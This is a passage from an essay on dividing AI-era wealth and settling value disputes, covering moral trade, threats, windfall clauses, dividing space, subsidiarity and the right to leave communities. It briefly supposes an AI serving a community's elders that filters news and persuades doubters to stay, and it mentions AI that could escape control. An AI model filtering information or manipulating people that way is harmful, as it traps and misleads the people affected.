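p × ln 90 + (1 − p) × ln 10 > ln 50

which means that p must be more than about 73%. The table gives the confidence a country needs before it should refuse equal shares.

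| Result of waiting | If every unit has equal value | If utility is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful division, 90/10 | 50% | 73% |
| War, leaving 54/6 | 92% | 96% |

Most of the pressure towards equality here comes from how destructive war would be. Diminishing returns add to it, especially if the parties expect to stay at peace.

Logarithmic utility describes personal comfort better than ambition. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very rich people may turn to whichever of their wants have the most slowly diminishing returns. Someone who wants to create as many happy beings as possible would value a tenth galaxy as much as the first. A leader who cares about being ahead of rivals might dislike equality even if it took nothing from them.

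### Trading between different values

Giving each of two groups half of every resource is wasteful if they want different things. Suppose one group wants to live well in the Milky Way, and another wants to fill distant galaxies with happy beings. The first group values the Milky Way at 9 and the other galaxies at 1, and the second group values them at 1 and 9. If each group takes half of both, each gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. If they trade so that each has all of what it prefers, each gets 9.

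In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible because people's moral views differ. In one of his examples, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for what they see as a large moral gain.

Trade can benefit even people with opposing goals. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so both would rather give the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. The trade can work even if each thinks their own side campaigns twice as effectively as the other. Each then values the original plan at a net $500 for their side, and should agree to trade if a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a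 dollar for their campaign.

Moral trade can also address some disputes that dividing territory can't settle. A person who wants no animal anywhere to suffer could offer other owners resources from their own galaxy in exchange for treating animals well. Similarly, Forethought expects that a minority who cared about digital minds could offer an indifferent majority something in return for improving those minds' lives, if the majority had to give up little to do so.

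Some values leave less room for trade. People who want bliss and people who want wisdom might both be happy with a society of blissful, wise beings. But if Annie and Bob want to devote all their resources to worshipping different gods, neither has much to offer the other. Forethought thinks trade is least promising between people who value every extra unit of resources equally and want to use those resources in very different ways.

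Traders also need to trust each other. Victoria has to know that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, which AI might ensure by monitoring and enforcing contracts. She also has to know that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which no contract can guarantee. Ord warns that people might start eating meat so that someone will pay them to stop. He thinks such incentives could waste much of the benefit in some areas but would rarely make trade harmful overall, because buyers would stop making offers that backfired.

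People have built few markets for moral trade. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. Its founder asked the election regulator for legal advice, but the commissioners split 3–3, and the site closed before making any trades.

### Threats

People who will give up resources to prevent harm are easy to threaten. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he'll probably think the world would have been better without her.

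Threats work by changing the baseline. Suppose the weak country in the war example builds a weapon that would destroy all 100 units if war broke out. Both baselines fall to zero, so an equal split of the gains raises the weak country's share from 26 to 50 without the weapon being used. When parties split the gains equally, a threat benefits the side making it if carrying it out would hurt the other side more.

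Dividing resources by bargaining power encourages everyone to build weapons they can threaten others with, even if the result is equal shares, and some threats will fail. Forethought argues that even a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out threats could ruin a good future, if suffering counts for more than happiness or takes fewer resources to produce. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose resources to those who are more willing.

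One defence is to exclude threats from the baseline, as Gauthier does. An enforcer would have to tell a threat from an ordinary refusal to trade. It could ask whether Alice would mistreat the animals if she knew nobody would ever offer her anything to stop. She could lie about this, though her behaviour before the negotiations would be useful evidence.

The researcher Tobias Baumann has proposed giving an AI a "surrogate goal" of preventing something harmless, which it would pursue as strongly as it tries to prevent real suffering. A person who wanted to threaten the AI could then threaten to cause the harmless thing, and nobody would suffer if they carried out the threat. But this works only if the person finds that threat as effective as threatening to cause real suffering.

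Preventing threats by law would be better, but Forethought is unsure whether everyone would accept such a system or whether it would last. The parties that expect to gain most from threats have the least reason to agree. Fixed equal shares would make it pointless to build weapons as leverage in the negotiations, but owners could still threaten each other afterwards.

### Shares that shift with predictions

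People could also share one AI instead of dividing resources. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) proved that the obvious design, which gives each owner's wishes a fixed weight such as 50% each, can leave all the owners worse off, by their own estimates, if they disagree about facts.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the color, and no fixed weights on their utilities can produce it.

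To get such results, the AI has to multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner had assigned to what the AI later observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's.

Over time, this could concentrate power. Suppose Alice gives each of ten events a 60% chance, Bob gives each a 40% chance, and all ten happen. Her weight is then 1.5¹⁰ (about 58) times his, or more than 98% of the total. The AI would serve almost only her values because she was a somewhat better forecaster, although forecasting skill is little evidence of better values.

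Bob agreed to the bet, so he has less to complain about than a citizen whose vote officials took away. But he would have a strong motive to break the agreement. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the parties must be willing to honour it after they know who was right. The result also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which may become less common if both get advice from accurate AI. To prevent an extreme outcome, they could agree that neither weight may fall below, say, 25%, though each would expect to lose a little by this.

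### What people would own without a deal

In practice, the baseline for any agreement about AI's benefits is what people would own if nobody shared. The *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that the richest tenth of people own about three-quarters of the world's wealth and the poorer half about 2%. Most people live mainly on wages, which are less unequal than wealth, but advanced AI might make wages a much smaller part of total income.

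In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that inequality could grow without an obvious limit if AI and robots can do every job. Until now, machines have needed workers, so building more machines has tended to raise wages. If machines no longer need workers, almost all income goes to capital. Trammell and Patel recommend taxing large fortunes, preferably through international agreement, because capital can move to countries that don't tax it. In a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, labour's share of income also falls towards zero as computing power grows.

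Differences in saving would then matter more. Suppose capital earns 30% a year and two people start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything, while the other has to spend half the return on living costs. After 20 years, the first will own almost 12 times as much as the second.

This outcome isn't certain. People may keep paying for care, teaching or art because a human provides it, and governments may tax capital heavily. Even extreme inequality doesn't have to mean poverty. If the world's wealth grew a hundredfold and the poorer half still owned 2% of it, they would have twice as much as all of humanity owns today. But they would have almost no influence over how the other 98% was used, including decisions about space or artificial minds.

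The baseline also depends on when people negotiate. Workers have more bargaining power while they can still strike than they will once AI has replaced them.

### Proposals for sharing the wealth from AI

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a binding promise by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In their illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%.

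World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Under the clause, a company with profits of 5% of that, or $6 trillion, would pay about $970 billion. That is only 16% of its profits, or about $118 a person if everyone got an equal share. Like Bostrom's common good principle, the clause is easy to accept early but would not give the public any control over a company's AI. A company that rich might also be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

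In 2021 Sam Altman proposed sharing assets as well as income. Large American companies would pay a yearly tax, in shares, of 2.5% of their value, and a fund would distribute the shares to adult citizens along with the proceeds of a land tax. At that rate, the original owners' stake in a company would halve in about 27 years. People outside the United States would get nothing, even though AI will affect them too.

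In 2024 Altman suggested giving everyone a slice of a future AI model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. If AI becomes the main way of getting things done, this would spread influence more directly than handing out cash would. But poor people might have to sell their slices to pay for food, and computing power would become concentrated again. A rule that let people rent out their slice for a year but never sell it would prevent permanent losses. The company that ran the data centres could still cut people off, so someone else would need the power to enforce people's claims.

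### Dividing space

Most of the resources humanity might ever use are outside the solar system, and nobody owns them yet. A 1967 treaty bars states from claiming territory in space. It is less clear on whether companies own what they extract there, and a 2015 US law lets American companies keep it. If ownership of stars goes to whoever arrives first, the owners of the best AI will probably take most of them.

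Equal division would give each person a great deal. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, or about 12 for every living person. But the stars are not equally useful, so someone would have to judge what makes two shares equal.

The law of the sea offers a partial precedent. A company that wants to mine the international seabed may have to propose two sites of equal estimated value, and an international authority then reserves one for developing countries. Because the company does not know which site it will keep, it has a reason to choose two valuable ones.

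An auction could take differences in values into account. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who divide an island's resources by bidding with equal numbers of clamshells. They repeat the auction until nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. If the two groups that valued the Milky Way and the distant galaxies differently bid with equal budgets, each would buy what it preferred and get 9 instead of 5. The auction would produce this result as it divided the resources, without the separate deal that bargainers would need.

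Some people, such as a group that only wants to keep Earth's wilderness as it is, would be satisfied with very little. Forethought argues that humanity should make room for people with such views, because even a small fraction of all resources could get them nearly everything they want. It also warns that under majority rule, most people could ban something a minority values highly, even if they barely care about it themselves.

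Permanent ownership of the stars would be a lock-in, because none would be left for people born later to claim. Humanity could instead grant long leases and leave most of space undivided until it knows more about who will live there. Someone would still need the power to end the leases, ideally with the approval of several independent groups.

Owners could not have complete freedom within their shares either. If an owner used a dozen stars to run billions of suffering artificial minds, buying the stars or paying for better treatment would reward the owner for causing the suffering and encourage other owners to do the same. A ban on causing such suffering would have to apply to every share from the start, so that owners could not demand payment for accepting it.

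## Leaving values to smaller communities

If people each controlled a share of the world's resources, they could join others with similar values and live by their own rules. Most value questions would then not need a common decision. One town could let its AI doctors help terminally ill people die while the next town forbade it, without anyone having to establish which town was right. Political philosophers developed this idea mainly for religious and cultural minorities, and some AI researchers now propose something similar for AI.

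### When separate rules satisfy more people

Suppose 60 of a town's 100 people want its AI teachers to lead prayers and 40 do not. Each person who lives under the rule they want adds one unit to the total. The town could impose one rule or split into two communities. Splitting would require 20 members of the minority to move, and each move would subtract half a unit. The two communities might also disturb each other, for example through quarrels over shared playgrounds. In the last row of the table, this spillover subtracts 0.3 units per person.

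| Arrangement | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for everyone | 60 × 1 | 60 |
| Two communities, if nobody has to move | 100 × 1 | 100 |
| Two communities, if 20 people move | 100 − 20 × 0.5 | 90 |
| The same, with spillovers | 90 − 100 × 0.3 | 60 |

At that level, spillovers cancel the gain. The totals are then equal, but the two arrangements differ in fairness. Under one rule, 40 people get nothing. After the split, even the people who moved have 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 units, and everyone else has 0.7. The people who moved would have done better to stay and lose the vote only if the spillover exceeded 0.5.

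People who dislike a territory's rules have to move to escape them, which is expensive. But many rules for AI apply to software, so two neighbours can use chatbots that give opposite answers about prayer without either of them moving. The case for separate rules is therefore strongest for the everyday behaviour of personal AI.

People will disagree about what counts as a spillover. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, Scott Alexander (2014) contrasts two principles of harm. The strict one lets governments forbid only violence and theft, while the loose one also covers indirect damage, such as tobacco advertising or the erosion of trust. Under the loose principle, almost any group can claim that its neighbours' way of life harms it. People will also disagree about whether animals' interests count. If those interests count, a community that eats meat imposes a great deal on its hens,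 even though it imposes little on its vegetarian neighbours.

### Sorting questions by level

Subsidiarity is the rule that the smallest level able to handle a matter should decide it. A well-known legal version is Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union. Outside the areas that belong to the EU alone, the EU may act only if member states, including their regions and towns, cannot sufficiently achieve the aims of the proposed action, and the EU can achieve them better because of the action's scale or effects.

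A proposal has to pass both tests. If states already do a job well enough, the EU may not take it over just because it would do slightly better. If states do the job badly but the EU would do no better, the job also stays with the states.

Applied to AI, the tests give roughly the following division.

| Question | Who bears the effects | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|
| Diet, worship and how a personal AI talks | Mostly the people who choose, if animals have no standing | Person or community |
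| What AI tutors teach children | Children, who did not choose | Community, with a common minimum |
| Where to build data centres | Neighbours who share the water and power | Region or country |
| AI-designed weapons, and AI that could escape control | Everyone | World |
| Creating artificial minds | The minds, and everyone they could outvote | World |

Whoever states the aim can influence whether a smaller or larger community decides. No country alone can rid the internet of AI-generated insults to religion, but if the aim is to let believers avoid such insults, each household can do that with a filter.

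Someone also has to enforce subsidiarity. The Committee of the Regions' *Subsidiarity* says that writing the principle into the EU treaty did not at first produce the expected results. A later treaty gave national parliaments a role in enforcing it. If enough of them object to a proposal, the European Commission must review it but may still keep it. Parliaments had forced three reviews by 2016. The Commission withdrew one of the proposals and kept the other two. A world body for AI would be tempted to interpret its own powers broadly, so it should not make the final decision on whether a question falls within them.

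### Communities that people can leave

Exit is the ability to leave a community whose rules one rejects. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout described it as a kind of market, in which many towns offer different taxes and services and people move to the one that suits them. Their moves show what they want without a vote. His model assumes that people know what each town offers, can move without worrying about work, and are unaffected by what other towns do.

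In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman, another economist, compared exit with complaint, which he called voice. He pointed out that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality often leave first. He thought Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries partly because the customers most likely to complain had switched to the roads. A community could likewise keep a bad AI because its best critics had moved away.

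Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a utopia made up of many communities. An outer framework protects them from each other and lets people enter and leave them freely, but each community's own rules can be as strict or as socialist as its members like, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains. Nozick thought nobody knew enough to design the best society, and he likened anyone attempting it to cavemen planning the best society for all time. Communities would instead compete for members, and people would learn what suited them by trying it.

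The framework has to restrain those Nozick called imperialistic utopians, who would force everyone into one pattern. A developer that wanted to build its own values into all the world's AI would be one. Nozick hoped to defend the framework from human ignorance alone, without moral claims about liberty. But a contest without rules would also teach people which communities can defend themselves. The encyclopedia suggests replies on Nozick's behalf, but the natural reason to forbid conquest is that it is wrong, and every community would have to accept that value.

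The political theorist Chandran Kukathas wants a weaker central authority. Kukathas's *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) describes a free society as competing and overlapping jurisdictions rather than a hierarchy. The review *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021) explains that the liberal society is the sea in this metaphor and associations are the islands. An association may be deeply illiberal as long as it tolerates other associations, does not enslave or physically coerce its members, and lets them leave.

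Alexander's archipelago has a stronger centre. A wizard reveals a group of empty islands, and like-minded people sail off to found communities there. A united government, UniGov, keeps several powers:

- It prevents invasions with an army that every community helps to pay for.
- It stops harms that cross borders, such as carbon emissions.
- It forbids communities to broadcast to others that do not want their media.
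- It gives anyone who wants to leave a free ticket, regulates how people raise children, and teaches every child about the other communities.
- It taxes people who use one community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

UniGov also runs a capital that must admit everyone. This government can inspect every school and destroy any city that stops people from leaving, though Alexander says it does very little.

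### A patchwork of AI systems

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to AI. The title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing a quilt than like seeing a deep truth more clearly. Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reject the assumption that people would agree if they reflected enough. They call this assumption the axiom of rational convergence and find it in Yudkowsky's work. They argue that many disagreements persist despite more education and information, so designers should ask how people can live together instead of looking for a single set of human values.

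Someone who believes in convergence could still support separate communities as experiments that help people find the right answer. Leibo and colleagues would keep the communities even if the experiments never settled the question.

They propose four design principles. An AI should have information about the setting it works in, because a joke that suits a comedy writer's assistant may be wrong for technical support. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the AI they use. AI systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval. And users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over AI systems.

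In practice, many communities might adapt the same base model. Its provider, a company, would write and maintain the rules common to all of them, which Leibo and colleagues call "fundamental safety guardrails". The communities' AIs could have different manners and still depend on one supplier that could change them all overnight. Leibo and colleagues warn against letting any one community grow dominant enough to threaten the whole arrangement. A supplier that every community relied on would be at least as dangerous, so communities would be safer if they could switch between base models or run their own copies.

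### People who cannot leave

Kukathas counts people as free if nobody forces them to stay in a community. His example is Fatima, a village wife and mother who accepts her life and may not know that she could leave. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, reply with the example of Meliha, who hates her life in a closed community but has never heard of any other. Even if she had, she might not survive the journey, and her upbringing has not prepared her to live anywhere else. Kukathas points out that every choice means giving something up, and that an employer who raises a worker's wages also gives the worker more to lose by leaving. But a raise does this by improving the job, while Meliha's community has made her worse off if she leaves.

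The political theorist William Galston sets a higher standard for the right to leave, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association*. People must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing, and be able to take part in another way of life. A personal AI could help with all of these by describing other communities, teaching a new language and finding work. An AI that served the community's elders could make leaving harder by filtering the news and persuading doubters to stay. The right to leave may therefore have to include private access to an AI that the community does not control.

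Children do not choose their community, and young ones cannot leave it. Kukathas admits that his theory leaves them at the mercy of their groups and would tolerate even genital mutilation. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), the philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that the right to leave must override any right of the group. She pointed out that girls often get less schooling and marry younger, so those with most reason to leave may be the least able to. She also wanted women to have a real say inside their communities, which matters to those who would rather change their community than lose it.

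Making exit easy can damage a community that its other members value. Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, would protect a minimal right to leave and spend more effort on helping adults who have left. She describes the "lost boys" who left or were expelled from a polygamous American sect, many of whom ended up unemployed or addicted to drugs. Help with work and civic life would have made it easier for them to live outside the sect, without changing the sect's schools. But this help would come too late for a child the community had already harmed. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that theorists see too few options because they overlook the state's role in making women and girls vulnerable.

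Even well-informed adults seldom leave for political reasons. Alexander notes that Americans can choose among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but jobs, friends and family keep most people where they are. He concludes that his archipelago is not a practical plan, partly because it needs empty land, though he would still like society to move in that direction.

People who leave also need somewhere that will take them. *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes how an association could shun a family and anyone who refused to join in the shunning. Each member would only be choosing whom to associate with, but the family would have no escape. AI agents that handled people's shopping, hiring and property rentals could make such a boycott almost complete. An open capital like UniGov's is one remedy, but people would also need enough resources of their own to get there and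 live decently.

AI could also weaken the threat of exit. Alexander expects oppressors to relent once their workers start leaving, but a community whose AI does the work would lose little if half its people left.

### Artificial minds and shared dangers

An artificial mind might be unable to leave, because its owner controls the hardware it runs on. Even if it moved to another data centre, the owner could keep a copy, so a second mind would remain and the owner would not lose a worker.

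Outsiders might never find out how a community treated such minds. Kukathas (2009), in *Two Constructions of Libertarianism*, imagines two societies that interpret liberty differently. In the Federation of Liberty, nobody may use force against a community that has not attacked them. Slavery could survive there, and would-be rescuers would have no right to inspect suspects' premises or records. The Union of Liberty makes every community respect its members' freedom, but this requires a single authority with a single definition of freedom, and that authority might suppress traditions that understand freedom differently. Kukathas considers the Federation arguably preferable.

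That choice is defensible for human communities, whose members can sometimes protest, escape or smuggle out a message, but much harder to defend for artificial minds. A single data centre could contain more suffering than any village, and people nearby might notice only its electricity use. Protecting the minds would require inspecting large data centres with a better test for machine suffering than anyone has now.

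Communities can also endanger each other by accident. If 100 communities each build a powerful AI, and each AI has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills everyone, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Under the same assumptions, a single AI for the whole world would carry a 1% risk, but whoever controlled it would have enormous power. Shared safety standards could reduce the risk without giving anyone that much power.

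Leibo and colleagues point out two obstacles to such standards. Communities may hesitate to begin until others join, and once the standards are working, each community can benefit from the safety while leaving the burden to the rest. Communities that agree everyone should survive must still decide how much each should give up for it.

### Who makes the common rules

Nozick's thought experiment leaves out most of the ways real communities affect each other. The blog post *the framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) accepts that communities would need some way to settle disputes. They would also need rules on weapons, dangerous AI, artificial minds and exit. Somebody must still have the right to decide these questions, which are few but include the ones with the highest stakes.

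Leaving the other questions to communities makes it easier to settle the ones that must be decided together. Believers and atheists can more safely accept a world body if it has no power over worship, and rivals have less reason to fight for control of it. But the body would still need to be set up legitimately, like any other first procedure, and have enough power to enforce its rules.

That force could become a danger, especially if AI soldiers obeyed whoever ran the centre. One safeguard is to make the centre stronger than any single community but weaker than all of them together. If it held 20% of the world's military strength and ten communities held 8% each, it could defeat two communities acting together (16%) but not three (24%). Three communities could then resist a tyrant at the centre, but they could also defy a fair ban on dangerous weapons. A larger share would help the centre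 enforce such a ban, but it would also make tyranny easier.

### Signs that the arrangement is failing

The clearest sign is that a community stops people from leaving. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, after about three million people had left. A community with AI could keep people in without a wall by withholding the records, money or digital identity they need elsewhere. A low number of departures proves little, since both Fatima and Meliha stay. Inspectors should interview members in private, ask whether they know where else they could go, and check how people who left are living a year later.

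Central rules may also keep growing, often because someone has found a new spillover. In 1942 the US Supreme Court let the federal government limit how much wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals. One farmer's crop had little effect, but the court reasoned that many such farmers together would affect trade between the states. Similar reasoning could justify global rules for almost any local use of AI. Observers should track how often the central authority claims new powers and how often it gives them up.

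One community may outgrow the rest without breaking any rule. Suppose ten communities start with equal resources. Nine grow by 2% a year, and the tenth, which reinvests everything and uses AI workers freely, grows by 20%. The tenth will own more than half of all resources within fourteen years and about 74% after twenty. By then it could ignore the centre or take it over. The others would need to agree on a limit, such as a tax that rises with a community's share, while they could still enforce it.
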